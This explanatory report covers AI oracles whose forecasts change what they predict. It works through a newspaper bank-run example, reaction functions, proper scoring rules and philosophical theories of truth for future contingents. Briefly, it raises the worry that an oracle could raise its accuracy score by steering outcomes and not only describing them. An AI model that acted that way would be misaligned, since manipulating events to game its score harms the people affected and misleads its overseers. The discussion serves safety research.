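# Truth and scoring for oracle predictions that influence their own outcomes

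## Oracles, forecasts and outcomes that react to them

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action, such as moving money, sending orders or running machinery. Many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle are about the future, such as whether a bank will fail or a company will find investors. Its answers to these questions are predictions, usually given as probabilities.

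A prediction can change the outcome it describes. If depositors read that their bank will probably fail, some will withdraw their money, making the failure more likely. For such forecasts, it is not obvious what would make them correct or how to score them.

### Why people proposed AI that predicts and does not act

Interest in oracles comes from the worry that a capable AI agent, a system that pursues goals in the world, could do a great deal of damage if it had the wrong goals. An oracle would make forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals, so it might be safer than an agent and still useful for many purposes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, trace this proposal to work by Stuart Armstrong and others from 2012 onward and to a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on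 the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, add that an oracle's narrower job might make it easier to align, or get to behave as its developers intend. A more recent version of the idea is called "Scientist AI". Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes the hope behind it, which is that agents are dangerous because of their drive to change the world, and a system that only states its beliefs should have no way to acquire that drive.

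AI forecasting is already strong. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The best specialised systems score 68.8 on the ForecastBench project's accuracy index, against 68.9 for a typical "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good forecasting record (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026).

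The oracle can still influence events through its answer, whenever readers trust the answer and can act in ways that affect the event. Rubi and Johannes point out that if a highly trusted oracle predicts a rise in share prices, people buy and the price goes up, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and the price goes down. An eclipse forecast, by contrast, has no effect on the eclipse. They also give the example of prediction markets (sites where people bet on events, so that the odds serve as a forecast), some of which have asked whether a named person will find a romantic partner. High odds make the person look desirable, while low odds suggest a hidden flaw, and either could affect who gets in touch.

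Harford remarks that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and many human predictions are. In the share-price case, though, the oracle's forecast would move prices even if the oracle were indifferent to them.

The problem predates AI. Heitzig connects it to a debate from the 1920s to the 1950s over whether public predictions of social events can be correct at all, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the philosopher Karl Popper among the doubters. Machine learning researchers now call a prediction performative when announcing or using it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts.

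People who work on oracles disagree about whether to eliminate performativity. Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's consequences, because that would remove any incentive to manipulate the world. Heitzig thinks the influence itself is fine, since people consult an oracle to be informed and therefore influenced, but worries about the oracle having several acceptable answers and some discretion over which to give. All three object to an oracle that steers outcomes, but they don't ask readers to ignore what it predicts.

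### Reports, reactions and the baseline

For a question with two possible outcomes, such as whether a bank will suffer a run, the oracle's report is the probability p it announces. This may differ from the probability the oracle believes.

The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that the event happens if the oracle reports p. For example, f(0.9) is the probability of a run once the public has read "90 per cent". The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody reads any report.

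The reaction function describes the effect of the announcement itself. A bank with a lot of bad loans might attract a gloomy report and also suffer a run, and the two would then occur together even if nobody had read the newspaper. Heitzig therefore treats the report as an intervention, so f(0.9) is what would happen if one set the report to 0.9 and left everything that came before it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues average over the other things the oracle is unsure about, such as what the central bank will do next week, so f(p) already includes them.

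They also assume that the oracle knows f and that the person asking does not. Someone who knew f could check any report against it directly and would have much less need for a way to reward honesty.

Heitzig derives the baseline from the reaction to an empty answer, which can be read as the oracle declining to reply. But a public refusal might itself frighten depositors, so it is safer to take the baseline as the case where no one receives any response, not even a refusal.

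If the forecast does not affect the event, f is flat, meaning that f(p) equals the baseline for every p. Ordinary forecasting theory assumes this case. When f is not flat, announcing a report can change the probability of the event. Here, a report is self-fulfilling if announcing it brings that probability closer to the report than the baseline was, and self-defeating if announcing it leaves the probability farther away. Both are matters of degree. (Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" more narrowly, for a report that exactly matches the resulting probability.) Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A confident answer brings in money and effort and so is partly self-fulfilling, while a bleak one may be partly self-defeating.

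### A newspaper forecasts a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give a simple example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use this number when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank is otherwise sound. Beliefs about a run therefore directly affect whether one happens.

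The reaction function in the example is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This is an illustration, not an estimate from the behaviour of real depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues give no baseline, so we assume that the chance of a bank run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing.

| Report p | Chance of a run f(p) | Miss: f(p) − p | Change from the baseline of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 | −0.219 |
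| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 | +0.646 |

A higher report means a higher chance of a run, except right next to zero, where the chance dips by about 0.0001. The newspaper can move the chance of a run from 0.3 down to about 0.08 or up to about 0.95 by choosing what to print.

Suppose the AI correctly calculates that the chance of a run is 0.3 if the paper prints no forecast, so it prints 0.3. Readers find this reassuring, presumably because some of them had feared worse. Fewer of them queue at the bank, and the chance of a run falls to 0.246. Of all the reports between 0.1 and 0.9, 0.3 is the furthest from the chance of a run once the report is published. By the definition above, it is self-defeating, as is every report from roughly 0.25 to 0.35.

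A report of about 0.35 is odder still, because it is wrong even though it has no net effect on the chance of a run. That chance is 0.3 whether the oracle announces the report or stays silent.

Other reports are more accurate. If the paper prints 0.9, the chance of a run rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so the report is exactly accurate. Reports of 0.1 and 0.6 are also exactly accurate. A report p with f(p) = p is called a fixed point of f, or a self-consistent prediction. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer a report of 0.1 to one of 0.9, but depositors and the bank would care a great deal which one appeared.

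The example also shows why "just say what you believe" gives the AI little guidance here. The AI believes the chance of a run is 0.3 if it says nothing, 0.246 if it says 0.3, and 0.9 if it says 0.9. Because its belief depends on what it announces, it has no single probability that it could form first and then report.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to get honest probabilities out of a forecaster, human or machine, is to score them. A scoring rule takes a report and the outcome that followed and returns a number, with higher numbers for better forecasts. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a run is q, and who reports p, expects to score

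S(p, q) = q × (score for p if there is a run) + (1 − q) × (score for p if there is no run).

The rule is proper if reporting p = q does at least as well as any other report, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every other report does strictly worse. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster maximizes their expected score only by reporting honestly, provided that the report does not affect the outcome.

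Two strictly proper rules are common. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is ln p if there is a run and ln(1 − p) if there is not. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already train large language models on an equivalent objective, because cross-entropy loss is the negative of this score. The quadratic rule gives 1 − 2(1 − p)² if there is a run and 1 − 2p² if there is not, which is a rescaled version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who reports 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the quadratic score never goes below −1.

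To illustrate strict propriety, suppose for now that the bank's depositors never read the newspaper. The chance of a run is 0.3 whatever the AI prints, and the AI knows this. The table below gives its expected score for several reports. The last column uses a rule that seems reasonable but is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Report p | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Probability given to the outcome |
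|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | −0.765 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | −0.639 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | −0.611 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | −0.632 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | −0.795 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | −1.643 | −0.14 | 0.34 |

The logarithmic and quadratic columns both peak at 0.3. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.58 − 2(p − 0.3)², so it falls by twice the square of the difference between the report and 0.3. Under the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected score is 0.3/p − 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.3. The last column keeps rising as the report falls, so a forecaster who believes that a run has a 30 per cent chance does best under that rule by reporting that it is impossible.

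There is a general reason why proper rules work, which Oesterheld and colleagues take from a 2007 theorem by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. For the quadratic rule this is G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q), a curve that sags in the middle, because forecasters who are nearly certain expect to score better than those who think it could go either way. Someone who believes q but reports p expects to score

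S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

which is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. If the curve bends upward everywhere, each such line lies below it except at the point of contact, so misreporting always costs something. With a belief of 0.3 and a report of 0.1, for instance, the line starts from G(0.1) = 0.82 with a slope of −1.6, and by 0.3 it has come down to 0.50. The honest score is 0.58. The theorem also runs in the other direction: every strictly proper rule comes from some curve that bends upward in this way.

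All of this assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. If the newspaper has readers, q can't stay fixed, because changing the report also changes the chance of a run. The report now affects both arguments of the AI's expected score, S(p, f(p)), and strict propriety alone does not guarantee that an honest report maximises it.

The newspaper's forecast leaves three questions open. When is the AI's reported probability of a run true, if printing it affects whether the run happens? Which reports are self-consistent, and does one always exist? And what does an accuracy score reward if an oracle can raise its score by changing the outcome as well as by describing it?

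## What could make a statement about an open future true

A forecast that states no probability is a simpler case to consider first. Suppose someone says on Monday that there will be a run on a bank on Tuesday, and nothing has yet fixed whether there will be one. Is that statement true, false or neither on Monday?

Philosophers call a statement about the future a future contingent if the event it describes is neither inevitable nor impossible when somebody makes the statement. Aristotle raised the problem in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, using a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* stresses that his problem concerns truth, not knowledge. Yesterday's events make the statement "There was a sea battle yesterday" true or false, even if we don't know which. It is unclear whether anything exists yet that could make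 a statement about tomorrow's battle true or false.

The philosophers and logicians in this debate write about sea battles, coin tosses and sunshine. None of them applies the theories to bank runs or oracles, so doing that here extends their work, but the theories don't depend on the kind of event. For now, this report assumes that nobody publishes a forecast for depositors to read.

### From truth today to inevitability

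The main reason to doubt that future contingents are true or false is an argument that nothing would be contingent if they were. If it is already true on Monday that there will be a run on Tuesday, the argument goes, then the run is settled and nobody can prevent it. If the statement is already false, the run is impossible. So if every statement is either true or false (a principle called bivalence), every future event is either inevitable or impossible.

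The weak point in the argument that future contingents lack truth values is the step from "true today" to "settled today". Hattiangadi and Besson (2013), in *The Open Future, Bivalence and Assertion*, note that this step is logically equivalent to the claim that unsettled statements are neither true nor false. Anyone making the argument therefore needs an independent reason for the step, or they have assumed their conclusion.

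In about 1380, the English logician Richard of Lavenham set out an argument that offers such a reason. It relies on the idea that nobody can now change the past. Lavenham was concerned with God's foreknowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a version without God, in the notation of Arthur Prior, who founded modern tense logic. Here q stands for "there is a run", F(1) means "in one day it will be the case that", P(1) means "one day ago it was the case that", and □ means "it is now settled that". The argument needs five principles.

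| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Future excluded middle | F(1)q ∨ F(1)¬q | Either there will be a run tomorrow or there will be no run tomorrow |
| Truth in retrospect | F(1)q → P(1)F(1)F(1)q | If there will be a run tomorrow, then yesterday there was going to be a run in two days |
| Return to the present | □(P(1)F(1)F(1)q → F(1)q) | It is settled that, if yesterday there was going to be a run in two days, there will be one tomorrow |
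| Necessity of the past | P(1)r → □P(1)r | If something was the case yesterday, it is now settled that it was |
| Settled consequences | (□(r → s) ∧ □r) → □s | Whatever follows from settled facts, by a settled connection, is itself settled |

Suppose there will be a run tomorrow. By truth in retrospect, it was the case yesterday that a run would happen in two days. That is a fact about yesterday, so by the necessity of the past it is now settled. The run tomorrow follows from it, so the run is settled too. This gives F(1)q → □F(1)q, which the short argument assumed. The same reasoning shows that if there will be no run tomorrow, that is settled as well. By future excluded middle, one or the other will be the case, so the run is already either inevitable or impossible. Since q could be any event, nothing is contingent.

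Lavenham thought the argument was valid and described four responses to it. One could accept the conclusion, deny truth in retrospect, deny future excluded middle (as he thought Aristotle did), or deny the necessity of the past. He preferred the last, which William of Ockham had defended earlier in the century. Most modern theories also give up either future excluded middle or the necessity of the past.

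A different response is to reject the inference. Ju and Grilletti (2018), in *A Dynamic Solution to the Puzzle of Sea Battle*, argue that the puzzle misuses reasoning by cases. On their account, an "if" clause narrows the range of futures under discussion. "If there is a run tomorrow, it is inevitable" is then true in one sense, because once we set aside the futures without a run, every remaining future contains one. "If there is no run tomorrow, that is inevitable" is true for the same reason. But each conditional concerns only part of the range, so it doesn't follow that either outcome is inevitable across all of it. Ju (2024), in *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time*, also finds Lavenham's argument unsound and gives an example from a well-known fable. A princess must point to one of two doors. If she points to the one with a lady behind it, she will necessarily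 be jealous, and if she points to the one with a tiger, she will necessarily be sorry. Before she points, though, it is wrong to say either that she will necessarily be jealous or that she will necessarily be sorry.

This explains why the conditionals sound so plausible. It does not settle whether Monday's forecast is true.

### Time as a tree

Most modern answers start from a model that Saul Kripke suggested to Prior in a September 1958 letter. Kripke wrote that if the future is open, time should look like a tree. The present moment has several possible next moments, each of those has several possible successors, and so on.

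In the standard version, a model has a set of moments and an "earlier than" relation between them. The relation may branch towards the future but never towards the past, so each moment has exactly one past. A history is a complete path through the resulting tree. Something is settled at a moment if it is the same on every history that passes through that moment, so a question that is open on Monday may be settled by Tuesday night.

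A small tree can represent the bank example. Two histories, h1 and h2, pass through Monday, labeled m0. On h1, Monday leads to m1, a Tuesday with a run, and on h2 it leads to m2, a Tuesday without one. The tree shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is or how strongly anyone should believe it will happen.

Six theories give truth conditions for "there will be a run" on a tree like this one. The table shows what each implies on Monday for the forecast of a run, the forecast of no run, and the claim that one of the two will come true. The entries for the theory with a designated actual future assume that this future contains the run.

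| Theory | "There will be a run" | "There will be no run" | "Either there will be a run or there will be no run" | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz's third value | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Future excluded middle |
| Prior's Peircean system | False | False | False | Future excluded middle and truth in retrospect |
| Prior's Ockhamist system | True on h1, false on h2 | False on h1, true on h2 | True on both | Necessity of the past |
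| Thomason's supervaluations | Neither | Neither | True | Necessity of the past |
| Designated actual future | True | False | True | Necessity of the past |
| MacFarlane's relativism, judged from Monday | Neither | Neither | True | Necessity of the past |
| MacFarlane's relativism, judged from Tuesday after a run | True | False | True | Necessity of the past |

### A third truth value

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that future contingents have a third truth value, "undetermined". A statement is true if today's facts make it true, false if they make it false, and undetermined otherwise. His proposal predates branching-time models, but applied to the bank's tree, it makes "there will be a run" true if every history through Monday has a run on Tuesday, false if none does, and undetermined if only some do.

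He extended the usual truth tables to cover the new value. The negation of an undetermined statement is undetermined. An "or" statement takes the higher of its two parts' values, with true ranked highest and false lowest, so it is undetermined when both parts are. "Either there will be a run or there will be no run" is therefore undetermined. This is odd, because the statement seems certain even to someone who has no idea what the depositors will do.

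Changing the truth tables won't help, as Prior argued in 1953. The trouble comes from truth-functionality, the assumption that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (2003), gives the argument in a very general form. Suppose that a rating agency may or may not downgrade the bank tomorrow, independently of any run, and that "there will be a run" and "there will be a downgrade" have the same indeterminate value. Now compare two statements:

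- There will be a run or there will not be a run.
- There will be a run or there will not be a downgrade.

The two statements differ only in that one has "run" where the other has "downgrade". Those parts have the same truth value, so their negations also share a value, and so do the two whole statements. This holds for any truth tables and any number of truth values. Yet the statement about the run alone is plainly true, while the mixed one could turn out true or false.

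Defenders of Łukasiewicz can reply that the certainty is an illusion. It seems obvious that if there will be a run, then "there will be a run" is true, and that if there will not be, it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who accepts these two principles and "either there will be a run or there will not" must accept that the forecast is already true or false. Łukasiewicz keeps the two principles and gives up the "either/or" statement. His position is consistent, but giving up that statement is a serious drawback. It also departs from Aristotle, who held that it is necessary that the battle will either happen or not.

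### "Will" as "will on every history"

Prior himself favoured a system that he named after the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. It keeps just two truth values and changes the meaning of "will":

"In x days it will be that q" is true at a moment if and only if q holds x days later on every history through that moment.

On Monday, "there will be a run" is false because h2 has no run, and "there will be no run" is false because h1 has one. The Peircean therefore has to distinguish "there will be no run", which is false, from "it is not the case that there will be a run", which is true. The Peircean gives up only future excluded middle. Every statement still has a truth value, and either it or its negation is true.

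Prior's reason was his belief in free choice. He thought that if a future event depends on what someone freely decides, nothing could make it true in advance that the event would happen. A bank run fits this well, since it consists of many people deciding to take their money out.

One drawback of the Peircean system is that it cannot express an ordinary prediction. Someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than that it might be sunny and less than that it must be. People also do not usually hear a difference between "it will not be sunny" and "it is not the case that it will be sunny". Todd, the leading recent defender of the view that all future contingents are false, replies in *Précis of The Open Future* by comparing "will" with verbs such as "think". "I don't think she's coming" strictly reports the absence of a thought, but listeners take it to mean "I think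 she's not coming". People could blur the two negations of "will" in the same way, even though they differ in meaning.

The Peircean faces a harder problem if the run happens on Tuesday, having to say that Monday's forecast was false, even in retrospect, although it described exactly what took place. According to Todd, MacFarlane objects that people ought to retract statements they know were false, whereas this forecaster seems to have been vindicated. Todd accepts that the verdict is hard to believe but thinks it matters little in practice. To demand a retraction, one would have to prove that there was no brute fact on Monday about what would happen on Tuesday, and no observation could establish that. He compares the Peircean to a philosopher who thinks there are no composite objects, and so strictly no chairs, but who does not ask people to retract their remarks about chairs.

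The reply works for conversation but is much less suitable for grading forecasts. A grader has to record a verdict on Monday's statement, and would have to mark every plain forecast of an open event as false, whatever happened.

### Truth relative to a history

Prior also developed a system inspired by Ockham, though he did not accept it himself. Here "will" simply looks forward along a single history:

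"In x days it will be that q" is true at a moment m on a history h if and only if q holds x days later on h.

So "there will be a run" is true on Monday relative to h1 and false relative to h2. The either/or statement is true relative to both. A statement is settled only if it is true relative to every history through the moment, so "it is settled that there will be a run" is false relative to both.

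The system blocks Lavenham's argument at the necessity of the past. On Monday, the statement "On Sunday, a run was two days away" is true relative to h1, because going back to Sunday and then forward two days along h1 leads to the run, but it is false relative to h2. So the statement is not settled on Monday, even though it is in the past tense. Ockham held that only statements genuinely about the past are beyond change. "There was a queue at the bank on Sunday" is one of these, and it reports what philosophers now call a hard fact. The statement about the run reports a soft fact, because its truth depends on what has yet to happen.

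Critics object that if the Sunday statement was true on Sunday, something must have made it true then, and whatever did so would have been a hard fact. Ockham's defenders see no reason why a later event could not make an earlier statement true.

This view also has a practical gap, because it doesn't tell a person speaking on Monday whether the forecast is true. That person is on both histories at once, and the forecast is true relative to h1 and false relative to h2. The logician Nuel Belnap, whose own view is close to this one, accepted the gap and assessed assertions differently. In his account, later events vindicate or impugn an assertion, and it doesn't need to be true or false when someone makes it. This comes close to how people judge forecasters in practice.

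The three remaining theories keep Prior's Ockhamist clause unchanged. They differ over how to get from truth relative to a history to the plain truth of something said at a moment.

### Truth on all histories

Richmond Thomason's answer, first published in 1970, is that a statement is true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. This method is called supervaluation. On Monday, both forecasts about the bank are neither true nor false, but "either there will be a run or there will be no run" is true because it is true on both h1 and h2. Thomason thus allows statements that are neither true nor false, as Łukasiewicz wanted, while still counting the either/or statement as true.

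MacFarlane (2007), in *Truth in the Garden of Forking Paths*, argues that "or" keeps its usual meaning even though an "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is. On each history, the statement is true exactly when at least one of its parts is, as in classical logic. It can be true without a true part only when we ask what is true on all histories together.

The theory also affects the argument for inevitability. The conditional "if there will be a run, then it is settled that there will be" is not true on Monday, because it is false on h1, where the run happens without being settled. But whenever "there will be a run" is true, "it is settled that there will be a run" is true too, because plain truth requires every history to agree. So Thomason can accept the inference from a prediction's truth to its being settled, while denying the conditional. Timothy Williamson has objected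 that supervaluation therefore undermines our normal way of reasoning, in which someone who can infer B from A may conclude "if A, then B". MacFarlane replies that only an inference that preserves truth on each history should support such a conditional, and this one does not.

Suppose the run has happened and a depositor says, "It was true on Monday that there would be a run." The remark seems right. But on Monday the forecast was true on only one of two histories, so by the supervaluational standard it was not true, and the depositor is wrong. Thomason himself later took up this problem. *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic* (Thomason 2007) solves it by tracking two moments, the one under discussion and the latest one whose events the speaker takes as given. The depositor speaks at m1, so both start at m1. "On Monday" moves the moment under discussion back to m0 but leaves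 the other at m1. "It was true that" then checks only the histories that pass through m1. The only such history in the bank's tree is h1, on which the run happens. The depositor's remark is therefore true, although "it is true that there will be a run" was not true on Monday.

Todd thinks that supervaluation still commits its defenders to the claim that one branch is the actual future, which they usually deny. Consider a lottery with two tickets and an open result. Supervaluationists accept that either ticket 1 will win or ticket 2 will win, so they should accept that there is a ticket that will win, even though neither ticket determinately will. Similarly, "one of these histories is the one that will happen" is true on every history and so is true. As Todd reports the exchange, MacFarlane maintains that supervaluationists and Peirceans share the same picture of time, without an actual future,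 and disagree only about the word "will". Todd and MacFarlane's dispute is therefore about whether the true sentence about "one of these histories" describes an extra fact or merely follows from how Thomason defined truth, and the formal system does not settle this.

### A designated actual future

Many people's first thought is that one of the branches is simply the one that is going to happen. Ockham and Lavenham believed this, adding that God knows which. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green gave the idea its modern name in 1994, when they described one history as marked with a "thin red line". The truth condition is short:

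"There will be a run" is true at a moment if and only if it is true there relative to the marked history.

If the line runs through m1, Monday's forecast is already true. The run is still not settled, because h2 also passes through Monday. The necessity of the past therefore fails, as it does for Ockham. People can find out where the line runs only by waiting, so even an oracle that knew every present fact about the bank and its depositors could not know whether its own plain forecast was true.

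Belnap and Green argued that the idea was incoherent. Marking one history through the whole tree is not enough, they said, because people also talk about what would happen at moments that may never arrive. Their example was a coin that will land heads, but could land tails, and if so would then land tails again, though it could land heads at that point. To make sense of this, there has to be a marked future at every moment, including those off the main line. Call the marked history for a moment t TRL(t). Belnap and Green proposed two conditions:

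- Every moment t lies on its own marked history, TRL(t).
- If t1 is earlier than t2, then TRL(t1) = TRL(t2).

Together these make branching impossible. Monday is earlier than both m1 and m2, so all three would have to share one marked history, in which a run both happens and doesn't happen on the same Tuesday.

But a believer in the line has no reason to accept the second condition as it stands. They need only require that TRL(t1) = TRL(t2) whenever t2 is later than t1 and lies on TRL(t1). Then m1 shares Monday's line, while m2 has its own. Belnap later accepted this weaker condition as a plausible alternative.

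The repair leaves a smaller problem at moments off the main line. Suppose Monday's line leads to the run, but at m2 there is no run. If we go back from m2 to Monday and then follow Monday's line forward, we reach the run. So at m2 the statement "On Monday there was going to be no run" would be false, although there is no run. The solution is to choose the history at the moment where the evaluation begins and keep to it throughout. Starting at m2, we then go back to Monday and forward again along h2, and the statement is true, as it should be. MacFarlane, who rejects the thin red line, agrees that Belnap and Green's formal arguments do not work against this version. In *A future for the thin red line*, Malpass and Wawer develop several more versions to defend the view.

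MacFarlane's remaining objection, a metaphysical one, is that if one branch is marked as what will happen, the others are not real possibilities. Someone looking at the whole tree from outside would see that only one continuation could still happen. The others would be possible only in the sense that we don't know they won't happen. He suspects that people believe in a marked branch because they picture themselves travelling through the tree, like passengers in a truck who don't know which way it will turn at a fork but know that it will turn one way. But the tree already contains all of time as one of its dimensions, so nothing in the model corresponds to a truck moving along it.

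The reply is that "will not happen" does not mean "could not happen", and that MacFarlane has not derived a contradiction from distinguishing the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has shown the theory to be inconsistent. It adds that supporters adopted the theory to avoid conclusions they found worse, such as that every prediction of an open event is false.

They can also appeal to how people talk. Hattiangadi and Besson argue that speakers should assert only what is true, and that listeners judge assertions by that standard. Since people readily treat some predictions of unsettled events as correct assertions, they must regard them as true. On this evidence, intuition supports bivalence, and so any theory on which such predictions are true or false, including David Lewis's. In Lewis's theory, worlds don't branch. Each speaker lives in one world with one future,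 and other worlds match it up to now and then diverge. MacFarlane objects that a future like this isn't really open. Hattiangadi and Besson answer that he has built his own theory of time into the word "openness". They seem right about that, but evidence about ordinary speech can show only what people take for granted when they predict things, not that one branch is marked as the actual future.

### Truth as judged from later

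MacFarlane's own theory starts from two conflicting reactions. In his 2003 paper, Jake says on one day that there will be a sea battle on the next. As long as both outcomes are possible, nothing favours calling the statement true over calling it false. The next day, Sally is clinging to a mast with cannon firing around her, and she tells Jake that his assertion turned out to be true. That seems right too. The two reactions conflict only if an assertion's truth value has to be the same whoever judges it and whenever they do so. MacFarlane gives up that assumption:

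A statement made at one moment and assessed from another is true if and only if it is true, at the moment of utterance, on every history that passes through both moments.

"There will be a run" is neither true nor false when assessed from Monday, because both histories count. It is true when assessed from m1, because only h1 passes through both Monday and m1, and false when assessed from m2. This formalises the practice of waiting for the outcome before marking a forecast, without assuming that the outcome was already a fact on Monday.

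The philosopher Gareth Evans had objected that views of this kind leave speakers with nothing to aim at. If an assertion can be correct at one time and not at another, it is unclear which time the speaker should care about. MacFarlane compares the situation to a game of rock, paper, scissors among several players, which still makes sense even though the same move can beat one opponent and lose to another, so that no one simply wins. He proposes that asserting something commits the speaker to answering challenges, either by giving adequate reasons for thinking that the statement is true as assessed from the time of the challenge or by withdrawing it.

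Under this rule, if someone proves to Jake on the first day that the battle is not yet settled, he has to withdraw his prediction. On the second day, he can answer the same challenge by pointing to the ships. Likewise, an oracle could not maintain on Monday that "there will be a run" while admitting that the run was still open. It would have to say something weaker, such as how likely a run is. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, doubts that even degrees of belief avoid the problem if the underlying statement has no truth value.

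Other critics doubt whether relativism can be stated consistently. Moruzzi and Wright (2009), in *Trumping assessments and the Aristotelian future*, argue that we cannot judge a statement's truth independently of judging verdicts about its truth. Anyone who says on Tuesday that the forecast was true seems bound to say that Monday's verdict of "not true" was mistaken. The later verdict trumps the earlier one, so the relativist can never point to a case in which both are correct. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019), in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation*, argue that the theory refutes itself even if one grants all of MacFarlane's assumptions.

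Todd and Brian Rabern raise an objection to both relativism and supervaluation that bears directly on the idea of a perfect oracle. Imagine an omniscient being, one that believes all and only what is true. On Monday it does not believe that there will be a run, because "there will be a run" is not yet true. On Tuesday the run happens, and by truth in retrospect it follows that on Monday there was going to be a run. The being did not believe this on Monday, so it was not omniscient after all. According to Todd, MacFarlane sees two ways out. Either what the being believed on Monday was not settled on Monday, or omniscience requires something less than perfect accuracy. Todd finds the first incoherent and the second implausible, and concludes that anyone who wants an open future should give up truth in retrospect instead.

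For an actual oracle, the second option seems less problematic than Todd suggests. We would not normally blame a forecaster for failing to believe something on Monday that no fact on Monday made true. An oracle could know everything there was to know at the time and still have missed something in retrospect.

### A newer worry about possibility

All six theories have some way to resist Lavenham's conclusion. Andreoletti (2024), in *Branching Time, Fatalism, and Possibilities*, constructs a similar argument that branching time cannot block. It involves two academics. Alice wants a journal to publish her paper, but persuades herself by the usual argument that publication is either inevitable or impossible, and stops working on it. Bob is less talented and hopes only that publication will be possible. He reasons as follows:

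- Publication is either possible or not possible.
- If publication is possible, its possibility is already settled.
- If publication is not possible, then even its being possible is ruled out.
- So whether publication is possible is already beyond anyone's control.

Andreoletti shows that each of Bob's premises is valid in the Ockhamist, Peircean and supervaluational systems. Something is possible at a moment exactly when it holds on at least one history through that moment. Whether it is possible is therefore the same on all of those histories, and hence settled. In a branching tree, possibilities can disappear as time passes, but new ones never arise.

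Andreoletti thinks this is close enough to fatalism to be a problem, because it means that no one can make an impossible event possible. But the conclusion is much weaker than Lavenham's, because it leaves open whether Bob's paper will be published, provided that some branch contains its publication. If Bob could improve the paper enough for a journal to accept it, such a branch exists, so publication was possible all along.

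The same holds for a forecast, although Andreoletti does not discuss forecasts. A newspaper's warning might cause a run that would not have happened otherwise, but it cannot create the possibility of that run. If the warning could lead to a run, some history through Monday already contains both the warning and the run.

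## When making the prediction is itself a branching point

Now suppose the newspaper prints its forecast at noon on Monday and depositors read it. The tree needs another fork, because what the paper prints can affect what depositors do on Tuesday. The work on branching time discussed above does not put an oracle's report into the tree, so this fork is another extension of it.

To keep the tree small, suppose the paper prints either "there will be a run" or "there will be no run", with no probabilities. Suppose also that depositors react deterministically, so each report leads to exactly one outcome. Then only four patterns of reaction are possible.

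| Depositors | If the paper prints "run" | If the paper prints "no run" | Reports that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw whatever they read | Run | Run | "Run" |
| Stay put whatever they read | No run | No run | "No run" |
| Obedient | Run | No run | Either |
| Contrary | No run | Run | Neither |

In the top two rows the report has no effect, and forecasting works as usual. The other two rows cause the trouble.

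### A statement that becomes true once the paper prints it

In the case of the obedient depositors, Monday morning has one possible history on which the paper prints "run" and a run follows, and another on which it prints "no run" and none follows. Nothing yet settles which will happen. If the paper prints "run" at noon, the history without a run no longer passes through the present moment, and the run is settled.

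The table gives the truth value of "there will be a run" before and after the paper prints "run". The entry for a designated actual future assumes that a run happens in that future.

| Theory | Monday morning | Just after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz's third value | Undetermined | True |
| Prior's Peircean system | False | True |
| Prior's Ockhamist system | True on one history, false on the other | True |
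| Thomason's supervaluations | Neither | True |
| Designated actual future | True | True |
| MacFarlane's relativism | Neither as judged that morning, true as judged from noon | True |

The theories agree after noon because they differ only over unsettled statements, but they still give different accounts of what the printing did. For Łukasiewicz, Thomason and the Peircean, the printing made a statement true that had not been true before. For someone who believes in a designated future, the statement was true all along, because the marked history already ran through the printing of "run". On that view, the printing still causes the run but changes only what is settled.

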